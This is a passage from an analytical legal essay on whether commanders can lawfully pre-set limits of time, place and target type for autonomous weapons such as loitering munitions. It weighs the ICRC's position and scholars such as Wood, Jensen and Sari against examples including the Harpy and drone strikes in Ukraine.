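Premises 1 and 2 are claims about the law, so lawyers can debate them in advance. Premises 3 and 4 concern the facts of a particular mission. The conclusion needs checking separately, because an attack can be lawful even if no one would be answerable for it going wrong.

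### Who has to do the judging

Hardly anybody disputes that humans make some decisions about an autonomous weapon before launch. In *Out of the Loop*, an early legal defence of autonomous weapons, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) observed that even a fully autonomous weapon involves humans, since somebody programs its parameters and somebody decides to use it in a particular place. They expected existing law to rule out some of these weapons and restrict the use of others, so they saw no need for a ban.

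When diplomats negotiated Article 57 in the 1970s, the Swiss delegation complained that the words "those who plan or decide upon an attack" might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Several other delegations agreed, but most wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, and the words stayed. Jensen (2020) concludes from this history, in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, that the duties reach every level of command, including the officers who send an autonomous weapon into battle. An officer who sets the limits of a box is planning an attack, so the duties apply to that officer too.

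Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot flies through bad weather to bomb a target that a planning cell, which includes a lawyer, has already approved. The pilot cannot see the target properly and has gathered no intelligence about it, so must trust the planners, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance. Armed forces routinely carry out attacks like this. The example shows that one person may rely on a judgement that another made earlier. But the planners had examined the specific target, which nobody has done for the radar that a loitering munition will find.

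Jensen goes further and argues that the law does not require human judgement in targeting at all. On this view, Article 57 prescribes an analysis, and a machine that could do it well enough would satisfy the article. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, argued similarly in 2019 that human control is a useful means of protecting civilians but not an end in itself. The ICRC, however, holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful.

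The lawyers whom Bruun and colleagues gathered in Stockholm gave four reasons why people may rely on machines only to a limited extent. Some rules expressly address humans, nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and some judgements depend on context that no technical indicator captures. The fourth reason was the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the public conscience.

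A defender of boxed autonomy can mostly stay out of this dispute, because people still make the legal judgement, just before launch. This defence fails when the box is so large that nobody could have considered what it contains, since either the machine is then making the judgement or nobody is.

### How large is one attack?

Most of the rules a commander has to apply in advance are about "attacks". Suppose a reusable drone searches for nine hours and strikes four times. Lawyers could count this as one attack or four, and could say that each attack begins when the drone is activated or when its sensors trigger a strike.

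| How to count | What the commander judges before launch | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole search is one attack | The total expected harm against the total advantage | A valuable strike can hide an unjustifiable one |
| Each strike is an attack that begins when the sensors trigger it | Only whether to start the search | The attack begins when no person is there to judge it |
| Each strike is an attack that begins at activation | Every strike the drone might carry out | Possible only if few things can happen |

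The ICRC takes the third view in its position paper, published in October 2025 and reissued with small changes in March 2026. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. Landmines offer a precedent, because under the 1996 treaty rules on mines, several duties that normally apply to attacks already apply when somebody lays the mine.

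The ICRC, which wants much tighter limits on these weapons, agrees with defenders of the box that the judgement comes before launch. In its view, that judgement is very demanding, because the commander has to account for every possible strike and every relevant change that is reasonably foreseeable. Bruun and colleagues report that governments disagree on how far in advance users can or must fulfil their duties.

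Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, prefers a broader meaning of "attack", noting that in law it can be a larger concerted effort. Wood uses this to argue against campaigners' demand for human control over each individual attack. If every strike counts as a separate attack, Wood argues, this demand would outlaw the systems that protect ships and tanks from missiles. It could also outlaw weapons that nobody calls autonomous, such as one that splits into several warheads with different targets.

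How much of an operation counts as one attack matters most for proportionality. An air force might launch munitions at six radars to open a corridor for its aircraft. Five of the radars stand in empty country and the sixth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would probably kill ten people. If the whole operation is one attack, the commander might weigh ten deaths against an open corridor and find them acceptable. But if the aircraft can get through once the other five radars are gone, striking the sixth would kill those ten people for almost no military advantage.

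The ICRC deals with this by letting the commander consider the wider operation while still judging each strike by what it contributes. Destroying the sixth radar counts for very little unless that radar could close the corridor by itself, in which case it counts for a lot. The strikes must also be related, for instance because they all help destroy one air-defence system. If a drone spends the day hitting unrelated lorries, its user has to justify each strike separately.

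The law also limits how broadly attackers can define a target. Article 51(5)(a) prohibits a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. A commander therefore cannot declare a whole town to be the objective and release a weapon against the military vehicles scattered through it.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a "specific military objective", at which every attack must be directed. According to Bruun and colleagues, some think a class of targets, such as enemy radars of a certain model, is specific enough. Others think that with an autonomous weapon the objective must be one particular target. Schmitt and Thurnher treated the choice of a class as a substantial human decision, since they described a weapon that attacks categories of targets selected by an operator as only "semi-autonomous".

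The stricter reading would make nearly every loitering munition illegal. The looser reading seems acceptable if the commander has good reason to think every member of the class within the box is a lawful target. Without that knowledge, naming a class only states what the commander hopes to hit and does not establish that the targets are lawful.

### Shooting down a shell and firing back

How far a commander can judge in advance depends heavily on what the weapon may hit, as iPRAW's two example weapons from 2019 show. Suppose a battery guards a military base and fires by itself, but only at incoming shells. An incoming shell is always a lawful target, so the commander mainly has to find out where fragments and stray rounds will land. The battery stays in one place, so if the area beneath its fire is clear and stays clear, the commander's initial judgement will hold for every shell it fires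 at.

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept such interceptors partly because a person constantly monitors them and can shut them down quickly, so their approval does not necessarily extend to an interceptor that nobody monitors.

The commander cannot make one judgement at dawn that is right for every case if the battery also works out where each shell came from and fires back. That judgement would have to cover places that nobody has looked at, including the school playground in iPRAW's example. The launcher may also have driven away, and the return fire would then hit a playground with nothing military in it.

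The commander could still set a box for the second battery. If reconnaissance has found enemy artillery and no civilians on a wooded ridge, the battery might fire back by itself at any source of fire on that ridge for the next half-hour, and refer any other source to an officer. The commander already has the facts that the legal tests require for the ridge. The enemy may respond by firing from the town, and the officer would then have to decide quickly and might often have to hold fire.

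### Does somebody have to be able to call it off?

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the hardest rule to reconcile with a judgement that ends at launch. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to stop once it "becomes apparent" that it would be unlawful, but does not specify who must stop it.

In the ICRC's view, the duty to gather information continues up to launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Without that duty, a defender of the box might argue that nothing becomes apparent when nobody is watching, and an army could escape its duty to cancel or suspend an apparently unlawful attack by not monitoring it. The ICRC concludes that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

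Against this, Jensen points out that nobody can recall a missile or a shell after firing it. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, trace the problem back at least to the catapult. If the law required every attack to be stoppable until impact, it would prohibit most weapons that armies have ever used.

Even so, Jensen says that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from the weapon's own sensors. On this view, the weapon may abort without human involvement. The ICRC accepts that such features can help, but not that simply having them fulfils the duty to take precautions.

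The comparison with the catapult becomes weaker as the search becomes longer. A howitzer shell may be in the air for less than a minute, and the crew can hold back the next one. If a munition circles for nine hours with no link to its operator, the operator cannot stop it at any point in those nine hours. The argument that nobody could have stopped it is also less convincing if the army had a munition with a link available and chose one without.

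As with warnings, the ICRC reasons that the rules on precautions may require using a weapon that allows a person to intervene, if doing so is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. The ICRC does not insist on a live operator in every case. If a weapon cannot allow timely intervention, the ICRC wants it to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it when it no longer serves its military purpose.

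The second premise therefore needs a qualification. People may make the legal judgement before launch, but they may give up the power to revise it only if keeping that power is not feasible, or if the box leaves so little to chance that keeping the power would not make civilians safer. A ten-minute search of a closed patch of sea might pass this test, but a nine-hour search of a coast with villages on it almost certainly would not.

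Attacks on people are harder to justify. The ICRC warns that using weapons that cannot recognise a surrendering or unconscious soldier, particularly in swarms, may violate the prohibition on fighting so as to leave no survivors. If it did, the order to launch would itself be the violation, however carefully the commander had chosen the area and time.

### Wood and Burri on limits set in advance

Wood's main argument is that meaningful human control depends on the "policy loop", in which people write the rules that a weapon will follow. The weapon carries out those rules in a separate "firing loop". (Both terms come from Sean Welsh.) Many critics, however, think control is lost when no human can intervene.

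An anti-tank weapon might have radar, sound and vibration sensors that can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Users who know this can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are not working but enemy tanks are still deployed. They can require several sensors to agree before it fires, or switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where a tank produces little vibration. Each choice rules out some possible outcomes, so the actual outcome follows more closely from what the users intended.

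If a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square and sends a weapon that can do so, Wood considers each vehicle it destroys a result of the soldier's will. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending". Mistakes do not change this. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building full of enemy fighters may also kill a civilian inside, but nobody concludes that the soldier had no control over the grenade.

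Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to surrender their judgement. The main example is software that recommends targets to headquarters staff. An officer who approves whatever the screen shows is formally in the loop but decides very little. The planner of a boxed attack, by contrast, has had to think about targets, bystanders and limits. The British findings on the Tornado fit this account, since the Patriot crew shot it down after trusting their computer.

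But the contrast depends on the planner being careful and the officer careless. Wood accepts that recommendation software can also improve people's judgement. A tired planner can copy yesterday's box without looking at the map, and software could propose the box.

Wood also seems to use the word "control" in two senses. Wood says that people who fire blindly into the air still control their weapon, but use that control in a dangerous and criminal way. Yet Wood also says that a machine is under meaningful control only if its users can reasonably foresee what it will do and know how to narrow the possible results. The person firing into the air does not seem to meet that standard. Control in the weaker sense does not show whether an attack is lawful. It helps support the second half of the conclusion, that somebody answers for the attack, because it ties the result to a person, but the first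 half has to come from the judgement about the box.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini report the philosopher Susanne Burri's view that conscientious commanders use an autonomous weapon only if they can identify conditions sufficient to make killing morally permissible. A commander who uses one without identifying such conditions is responsible for any unacceptable harm that follows.

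For the commander's knowledge to be "sufficient", the commander has to know, roughly, that anything in a certain bay that matches the profile during the next twenty minutes will be an enemy warship, and that no civilian vessel will be close enough to be harmed. If that is true, it does not matter which ship the weapon finds first. Knowing only that the enemy has warships in the bay is not enough. Burri's condition is about morality, but the ICRC's legal demand that every possible strike be lawful has much the same structure.

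### Three jobs for a human

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that commanders can often know that much. They judged boxed, denied and supervised autonomy by three purposes of human control, and they turn these purposes into roles that humans must keep in any attack. These roles are the "fail-safe actor" against malfunctions, the "accountability attractor", whom a court could hold criminally responsible, and the "moral agency enactor", who makes the decisions about people's lives.

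The fail-safe role is the hardest to carry out before launch. Image-recognition software has mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would notice at once. Even a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers overall may therefore make some that no soldier would. Planners can prevent the mistakes they know about, but a person supervising the weapon after launch might also catch one that nobody had imagined.

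To explain what commanders can control, the two authors use Johannes Himmelreich's idea of "robust tracking control". A commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order the commander can give that passes two tests:

- If the commander gives the order, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations.
- If the commander does not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of them.

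Suppose a commander wants to destroy a fixed radar on a headland without harming civilians. If the area is closed and the weapon is reliable, the order to launch will achieve this in any similar circumstances, and without the order the radar will survive, so the commander has control. The desired outcome may also be a probability, such as a 95 per cent chance of destroying the radar, so some risk is compatible with control.

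Now suppose the radar is mounted on a lorry. One afternoon it stays on its hillside. On another, which looks the same to the commander at launch, the crew drives it to a hospital car park an hour later. The same order harms no civilians on the first afternoon and many on the second, so the commander does not control whether civilians are harmed. Better information could restore control. If the commander knows that the crew needs three hours to pack up the radar and that the search lasts twenty minutes, the second afternoon is no longer a relevant possibility.

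Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that commanders must be highly confident that their picture of the battlefield is accurate in every relevant way. That confidence falls in cluttered places, in fights between several machines, and during long searches such as the Harpy's.

The third role rests on human dignity. Burri sees nothing disrespectful in a machine killing an enemy combatant, just as there is nothing disrespectful in a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this view reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. They cite the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that even in war, whoever kills must acknowledge the victim as a person, and that this cannot happen if nobody decides whether that victim should die.

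Wood would answer that machines decide nothing and that the person who launches the weapon decides on every death it causes. This is more convincing when the commander knows who is in the box than when the commander knows only what kind of heat pattern the weapon will attack. Most boxed weapons now in use attack missiles, radars or ships, so the objection affects them less, although an attack on a warship can kill its crew.

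Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude from the three roles that boxed autonomy alone does not provide meaningful human control unless the limits on space and time are "so severely circumscribed" that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to a human. They also want an operator to confirm before the strike that nothing relevant has changed, even when planners have chosen known targets in advance.

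### Who answers for an unlawful result

Suppose a loitering munition sent to destroy military radars hits a weather radar at a civilian airport and kills two technicians. Whether anyone is guilty of a crime depends on what the commander knew.

In one version, the commander knew that the airport was inside the box and that the munition could not tell the two kinds of radar apart. Knowledge is then fairly easy to prove. In another version, the commander never looked at the map. That is careless, and probably a breach of the duty to verify targets, but a prosecutor who has to show intent or knowledge may fail. (Some international judgments have accepted recklessness for certain war crimes, which would make this version easier to prosecute.)

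In a third version, the commander had excluded the airport from the box and tests had shown that the munition ignored weather radars, but a strange software error sent it to the airport. A court would very probably, and rightly, acquit the commander.

Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that the third version will become common. Commanders could blame a bizarre error or an unexpected interaction with enemy machines. Engineers, programmers, manufacturers and legal reviewers could each say that they had only a small part in the decision, or that nobody can test a weapon against every battlefield. There might then be nobody to punish for an act that would be a war crime if a soldier committed it.

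The two authors also reject the proposal that the state should pay for all civilian damage, whoever was at fault. They do not think compensation can replace a criminal trial, because compensation repairs harm while a trial condemns a wrong. They cite the Nuremberg tribunal, which held that international crimes are committed by "men, not … abstract entities".

Jensen argues that there is no accountability gap, because Article 57 covers everyone who plans or decides, from local commanders to those who develop and approve the weapon. Jensen also draws on the legal scholar Laura Dickinson, who recommends administrative accountability through inquiries, sanctions and reforms within the armed forces. These measures do not require proof of criminal intent.

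Both sides can be right. Somebody always has a legal duty when a boxed weapon attacks, as Jensen says, but there may be nobody a court could convict, as Amoroso and Tamburrini worry. Howitzers raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since the crew may be entirely innocent if a defective shell lands on a school. In its paper, the ICRC insists that people remain accountable but expressly leaves aside how to hold them to account.

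The conclusion of the five-step argument is therefore too strong. Even if all four premises hold, it follows only that the attacks are lawful and that identifiable people had to judge them. It does not follow that anyone will be punished when the premises turn out to be false. A small box makes punishment more likely, because a commander who approved a twenty-minute search of a few square kilometres can hardly claim not to have known about the airport in the middle. A commander who approved a nine-hour search of 400 square kilometres might really not have known about it.

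### Where the two sides meet

Wood and the critics disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and both would keep the interceptors. Wood thinks responsible use requires narrow limits on place and time, rejects weapons that keep learning in the field, and says that showing how people can control a weapon is not an argument for using it. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that control is compatible with some risk, and that a strict enough box could meet their standard.

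They disagree about cases like the Brimstone anti-tank missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini have no objection to a salvo of missiles that divide up a line of tanks the attacker has already identified, because a person has chosen every tank in the line. They do object when the pilot only designates a "kill box" and the missile searches for tanks inside it. They call this a borderline case, since no sensible pilot would fire a missile into a box without good reason to expect targets there, but they still think a link is missing between the pilot's decision and the tank that is hit.

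They add that an early version of the Brimstone missile, which could only search for targets on its own, did not meet the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had existing missiles modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser.

Wood's anti-tank weapon uses the same kind of radar as Brimstone, and Wood would ask whether the pilot knew that the missile might mistake a bulldozer for a tank and chose the box with that in mind. That seems the better question, but the answer will often support the critics. "The tanks in this box" means nearly the same as "those four tanks" if the pilot has just watched four tanks drive into an empty valley. But if the pilot knows only that tanks passed through the valley that morning, the two phrases mean different things, and the missile may detect a farmer's tractor first and attack it.

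## Do the conditions stay true after launch?

The pilot's judgement may be right when the missile is launched but becomes wrong if a farmer then drives into the valley. Boxed autonomy assumes that the surroundings will stay as people judged them and that the weapon will stay within its limits. How safe these assumptions are depends partly on the type of target the weapon searches for.

### Listed targets and targets of opportunity

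Deliberate targeting is one of two ways of choosing targets in NATO doctrine. Staff locate and describe a possible target, check how reliable their intelligence is, and decide with legal advisers whether it is a military objective. The commander then puts it on a list of approved targets. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the commander approves the target as a file describes it, and may do so weeks before the strike. The doctrine therefore adds a last step, positive identification, in which the people about to fire check that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

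Dynamic targeting is used for objects that were not included in this process. Forces may have known that a launcher existed, for example, without knowing where it was, or they may not have expected it at all. They find it, track it and decide on the strike in quick succession, often within one small team. They know less about the target than planners would, but they are watching it while they decide.

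A box suits deliberate targeting better than dynamic targeting because planners can study one known place in advance. Dynamic targeting makes up for the lack of preparation with current observation, but an unwatched weapon searching for a launcher somewhere in a forest has neither. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a box may not be enough even for deliberate targeting where the surroundings are disorderly, citing the Harpy as an example.

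### A Harpy and a radar that moves

IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the manufacturer Israel Aerospace Industries, describes the munition as "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget". As it circles its search area, it compares each radar signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the munition breaks off the attack. IAI advertises that users can launch it without knowing the target's location. People therefore choose the type of target in advance, as in deliberate targeting, but the munition finds the individual radar during the mission. The newer Harpy NG can stay in the air for about nine hours, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016).

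Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the object is a military objective, and confirming that this particular object is the one to attack. With a Harpy, people complete the third task before launch, when they decide that certain radars are lawful targets. The munition does some or all of the other three. Sari considers its share modest because it recognises a radar by the signal that defines the category. That signal is good evidence that the object is a radar, but none of the Harpy's tasks includes examining what is next to it.

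Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs an enemy radar on an empty ridge at 5.20 in the morning. At 6.00 a Harpy begins a nine-hour search of the surrounding 400 square kilometres, which include a town with a hospital. At 9.00 the radar's crew switch it off, drive into the town and park beside the hospital. When they switch it on again at 11.00, the Harpy detects the signal, finds a match and dives.

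Suppose a commander approves a strike after weighing the harm it would cause on an empty ridge, but after launch the enemy parks the target vehicle beside a hospital. The weapon is working properly, and the vehicle is still a military objective of the right type, inside the area and within the time limit. However, the commander's assessment did not include harm to patients. The enemy may be breaking the law by parking there, but the attacker still has to take that harm into account.

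A careful commander would have excluded the hospital from the area before launch. That works for buildings on the map, but the commander's judgement can fail even if the radar never moves. Suppose that at 10.00 forty people who have fled the town set up camp beside the radar on the ridge. The Harpy's seeker detects only radar signals, so it cannot detect the camp or the hospital. Its automatic abort does not help, because it triggers only when the radar stops transmitting.

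Sari concludes that nobody can finish the proportionality assessment before launch if the munition has yet to find its target, because the expected harm depends on where the target is. Amoroso, in a 2020 book that Sari cites, concluded more narrowly that proportionality can be settled at the planning stage only for weapons that do not loiter and that attack deliberate targets. Amoroso's view seems closer to the truth, though it may be too strict about loitering. If a radar can be in only three places during a short search, the commander can assess the expected harm at each, but over nine hours the radar could be in too many places to assess.

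Sari sees three ways to deal with what remains. The weapon can send what its sensors detect to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the proportionality judgement itself, which is beyond current software. Or it can break off whenever it detects a possible danger to civilians, which would severely limit its military use. A Harpy that detects only radar signals cannot do the third. StrategyPage reports that an operator can also steer the Harpy by video, although IAI's brochure mentions only the radar seeker. If somebody is watching through a camera, the weapon is no longer operating unsupervised within preset limits.

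### The same mission with ten minutes

If the commander limits the Harpy's search to ten minutes, the benefit depends heavily on how old the photograph is, because the commander's information starts to age when the drone takes the picture, before the search begins. The table uses an assumed speed of 40 kilometres an hour for the radar's lorry and leaves out the time its crew need to pack up.

| | Nine-hour search, photograph taken 40 minutes before | Ten-minute search, photograph taken 40 minutes before | Ten-minute search, photograph taken as it begins |
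|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the photograph at the last possible strike | 9 hours 40 minutes | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| How far the radar could have driven | About 390 km | About 33 km | Under 7 km |
| Can the munition detect the hospital or the camp? | No | No | No |
| Can the radar's crew keep it off until the search ends? | Only by giving up their radar for the day | Easily | Easily |

The search is 54 times shorter in the second column than in the first, but the photograph is only about 12 times fresher at the last strike. The radar could still reach any part of the area in 50 minutes. The commander can rule out most of the area only with a fresh photograph, and can then check what stands within seven kilometres of the ridge.

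A shorter search reduces the risk from people arriving during it, as in the earlier model of lorries in a box. A camp set up between the photograph and the start of the search is as exposed as before. The shorter search also does not make the munition better at telling a military radar from a similar civilian one.

The last row shows the military drawback. StrategyPage notes that air-defence crews have long switched their radars on for only a few seconds at a time, so that missiles cannot home in on them. A munition that circles for hours can wait for the next transmission, but a crew can keep its radar off throughout a ten-minute search. Covering the whole nine hours would take 54 such searches. However, if the attacker needs the radars off only while its aircraft cross the coast, ten minutes may be enough, because the attacker achieves its aim if the crews keep their radars off.

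### Enemies who adapt

Testers measure how often a munition makes mistakes on the objects they show it. An enemy who learns how it chooses targets will try to present it with different objects, so its error rate in war may be higher than in any test. The ICRC argues that deception, hacking and unforeseen interactions with enemy weapons make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

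Some deception, such as a decoy in an empty field, only wastes the attacker's munitions. Disguising military vehicles as civilian ones is more dangerous for civilians, because the attacker may widen the target profile to catch the disguised vehicles. That puts people in real civilian vehicles at risk.

One response is to narrow the profile, for example by requiring two sensors to agree. Suppose each sensor recognises 90 per cent of real targets and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of harmless objects. If their errors are independent, the two together wrongly accept only 0.25 per cent of harmless objects, but they also recognise only 81 per cent of real targets. The improvement depends on that independence, which an enemy removes by finding a way to deceive both sensors at once.

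A shorter search gives the enemy less time to react, but only if the times are hard to guess. If every search lasts ten minutes and begins at dawn, the enemy will plan around that schedule.

The ICRC wants users to understand, before they launch a weapon, how it reacts to deception. It draws a comparison with guided bombs, where a crew has to know whether the bomb is guided by satellite signals or a laser to judge how enemy jamming or smoke would affect it. With an autonomous weapon, the crew also has to know what the weapon might select as a target instead of the intended one.

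### Lost signals and drifting positions

Interference with navigation threatens the second assumption, that the weapon stays within its limits. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, one expert says that if a drone has to fly 200 kilometres on its own, an error may occur along the way, and the drone could then endanger civilians or friendly troops.

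Suppose that without satellite navigation the drone's position error can grow to 1 per cent of the distance flown. After 200 kilometres, the drone may be two kilometres from where its computer places it. If the permitted area is ten kilometres by ten, the planner has to program a border two kilometres inside the real one on every side. The drone may then search only six kilometres by six, or 36 of the 100 square kilometres. The margin protects the village just outside the area, but the attacker loses almost two thirds of the search area.

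Better navigation would reduce the loss. Some Ukrainian drones compare camera images with stored satellite maps, as Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* reports. This works as long as the ground still looks like the map, but heavy snow or a month of shelling may change the ground.

An enemy can use jamming to defeat a weapon that stops whenever it loses its link to the operator. A compromise would be to let the weapon continue if a person had already chosen its target when the link failed, but make it stop if it was still searching. The attacker would then lose only the weapons that were still searching, and no weapon would choose a target that nobody had seen. Many Ukrainian drones already continue to a target that a person chose before the link failed.

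### Conditions nobody tested

The Harpy recognises a radar by its signal, but newer weapons have to recognise objects by their appearance, which is harder to define. Sari's second example is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. Rafael says the bomb's software learns before the strike what a type of target looks like, then matches the camera's picture against what it has learned. A person normally assigns each bomb its target. Sari considers what would happen if an air force instead sent such a weapon to search an area for, say, mobile artillery.

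The weapon would then be looking for visual features that usually go with artillery, such as a long barrel on a tracked hull. Its reliability would depend on how well those features distinguished artillery from other objects. It might mistake a drilling rig for artillery from some angles or miss a gun under a camouflage net. It would also have to follow the chosen vehicle from detection to impact without switching to another one.

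In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood replies that a reliable weapon's mistakes will be fairly predictable, so commanders can plan around them. Wood adds that some risk of hitting the wrong object does not by itself make an attack unlawful, particularly if the weapon is the most discriminating one available. Wood is right about mistakes that are already known, but the argument helps less with a weapon trained in summer and used in February, because nobody yet knows what it will confuse.

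The limits can forbid attacks in conditions outside the tests and require the weapon to return or disarm itself if it meets them. The software must then detect that conditions are unfamiliar. It may easily detect fog but miss an unusual paint scheme. The military drawback is that the weapon stays on the ground in bad weather, when pilots also see poorly and commanders may want it most.

### One fault in forty weapons

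Forty munitions with the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas forty gunners make different ones. Suppose each munition has a 2 per cent chance of striking the wrong object. On average 0.8 of the forty will do so, whether or not their errors are connected, but a shared fault makes a large failure far more likely. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more munitions strike the wrong object is about one in 200 million. If a single shared fault causes all the errors, there is a 2 per cent chance that all forty do.

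A small box for each munition does not prevent this. Forty commanders could each launch one into a carefully chosen area and accept a 2 per cent risk, without anyone having considered what happens if the fault appears in every box at once. Adding a second system of the same type may not provide a check either. Two Patriot batteries had made the same misidentification when a Patriot missile shot down the American F/A-18 in April 2003.

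The attacker can launch five munitions, look at what they hit, and only then launch the other thirty-five. If all forty share a fault, only five go wrong. But the first five also warn the defenders, and the attacker loses the advantage of all forty arriving at once. The attacker can also mix weapons with different software, though each version then needs its own tests and legal review.

Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, add a further difficulty. Wood and colleagues ask what an armed drone will do if it loses contact with the swarm or its leader. The ICRC warns that complex swarms may behave in ways that nobody programmed, so users can describe the outcome only as a range of probabilities. It concludes that such swarms would probably be indiscriminate by nature if they rely on machine learning. That conclusion should not extend to forty munitions that each search a separate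 strip of ground without communicating, because they do not influence one another, though they may share a fault.

### Ukraine: locking on and choosing

The best-documented autonomy in Ukraine covers the last seconds of an attack. In August 2026 El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reported on a Business Insider interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. Zhluktenko said many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock". The operator finds and marks a target on the screen, and the software keeps the drone on course if the link fails. The link can fail because of Russian jamming or because a steep dive breaks the drone's satellite connection.

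Under the ICRC's definition, this function alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the object. Both assumptions are also much safer than with a Harpy, because a person saw the target and its surroundings seconds before impact and little can have changed since. Somebody may still step out of a doorway in those seconds, when the operator can no longer turn the drone away.

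Ukraine describes Operation Spider Web, its attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, in terms closer to a box. According to Dnes.bg, Ukraine said that it hit 41 aircraft and that some drones that lost their signal used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route. It said their warheads activated automatically when they detected their targets. If so, people had fixed the type of target and the place in advance, and parked bombers on a military airfield are about as favourable a case for such limits as a planner could find. But the account comes from the attacker and leaves unclear whether a person had picked the individual aircraft.

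The strike on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is the strongest public evidence of a drone choosing its own target. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer in the wreckage. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition software on it was unencrypted and still readable. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* adds that drones recovered in the region had no communication antennas, which first made Ukrainian commanders suspect that nobody was steering them.

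These findings come from one side in the war, and the conclusion that the software picked the propane tanks is an inference. But wreckage with readable code is much better evidence than a brochure. If the account is correct, changes in the surroundings after launch do not seem to explain the deaths. The gas station was already a civilian site when the operators sent the drone towards its general vicinity. The software had apparently learned to attack fuel tanks regardless of who was standing beside them, so the fault lay in what the drone's users allowed it to hit and where they sent it.

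Other wreckage shows only what a drone could do. Ukrainian military intelligence has said that another Russian model, the V2U, can select targets with the same kind of minicomputer, but that does not establish who or what chose the target in any particular V2U attack.

### Libya and other unconfirmed reports

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya published the most famous report of an autonomous attack. It wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish Kargu-2 had hunted retreating fighters in 2020, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that any particular Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or that one had killed anybody in that way. The ICRC cites the report when it discusses current military trends, but does not present it as proof of an autonomous killing.

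Much of what the public knows about such weapons comes from a few sources, often linked to manufacturers with a commercial interest in how advanced their products appear, according to a post on the ICRC's blog (2023) that uses the Kargu-2 as an example. Watts and Bode, in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, also warn that outsiders do not know the rules of engagement under which armies use these munitions. A weapon may have an autonomous mode that its users never switch on. An autonomous attack may have happened in Libya, but nobody has publicly shown that it did.

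Broader claims need similar caution. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, writes that autonomous weapons have already been used heavily in wars in Ukraine, Gaza, Yemen, Iran and Sudan. But its table of examples lists two of the munitions, the American Switchblade and the Iranian Shahed-136, as having a human in the loop, so they would not count as autonomous under the functional definition.

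### Limits that are loosening

In a summary added to its position paper in March 2026, the ICRC found a recent trend towards loosening the constraints on where, and against what, autonomous weapons may be used. It warned that this trend, together with swarms and the use of artificial intelligence in targeting, risks eroding the limits that humanitarian law sets. In the same paper, the ICRC states that armed forces still typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. The trend is therefore away from a fairly strict practice, and the ICRC supports its finding mainly with developments in military interest and investment, not with a count of attacks.

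According to the 2023 post on the ICRC's blog, the earliest loitering munitions, such as the Harpy, targeted radars, but armies have since used others against many kinds of object and against people, including in populated areas. Most of this is not yet evidence about boxed autonomy, because an operator still approves the strike with many of the newer munitions. But if armies switch on autonomous modes in these weapons, they will do so in places where the surroundings change quickly.

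Supply lorries may be the next type of target. One of UNN's experts says that artificial intelligence helps select and recognise targets in practically every long-range Ukrainian strike on Russian logistics that drone units show publicly. The operator is often too far away or too slow to fully control the final phase. Because a lorry's legal status depends on its use, these strikes rely far more on current intelligence than a Harpy's attack on a radar does. The UNN article also says that fully autonomous weapons are still premature and that operators will probably remain necessary in the medium term.

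In a war with heavy jamming, an army that uses short searches, narrow target profiles and weapons that stop when they lose contact will miss targets that a less careful enemy hits, which puts it under pressure to loosen these limits. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, accepts that the military value of autonomy is hard to give up, but argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh that value.

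Loosening the limits may not require a new weapon. Sari recounts that when reporters asked Rafael whether the SPICE-250 could attack a second target if it failed to find its first, the company replied that this depended on the user's policy and rules of engagement. It also said that a future upgrade might add automatic selection of a second target. An air force with that upgrade could loosen the limits by changing an order, and outsiders couldn't tell by looking at the bomb.

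## Rules that prescribe limits in advance

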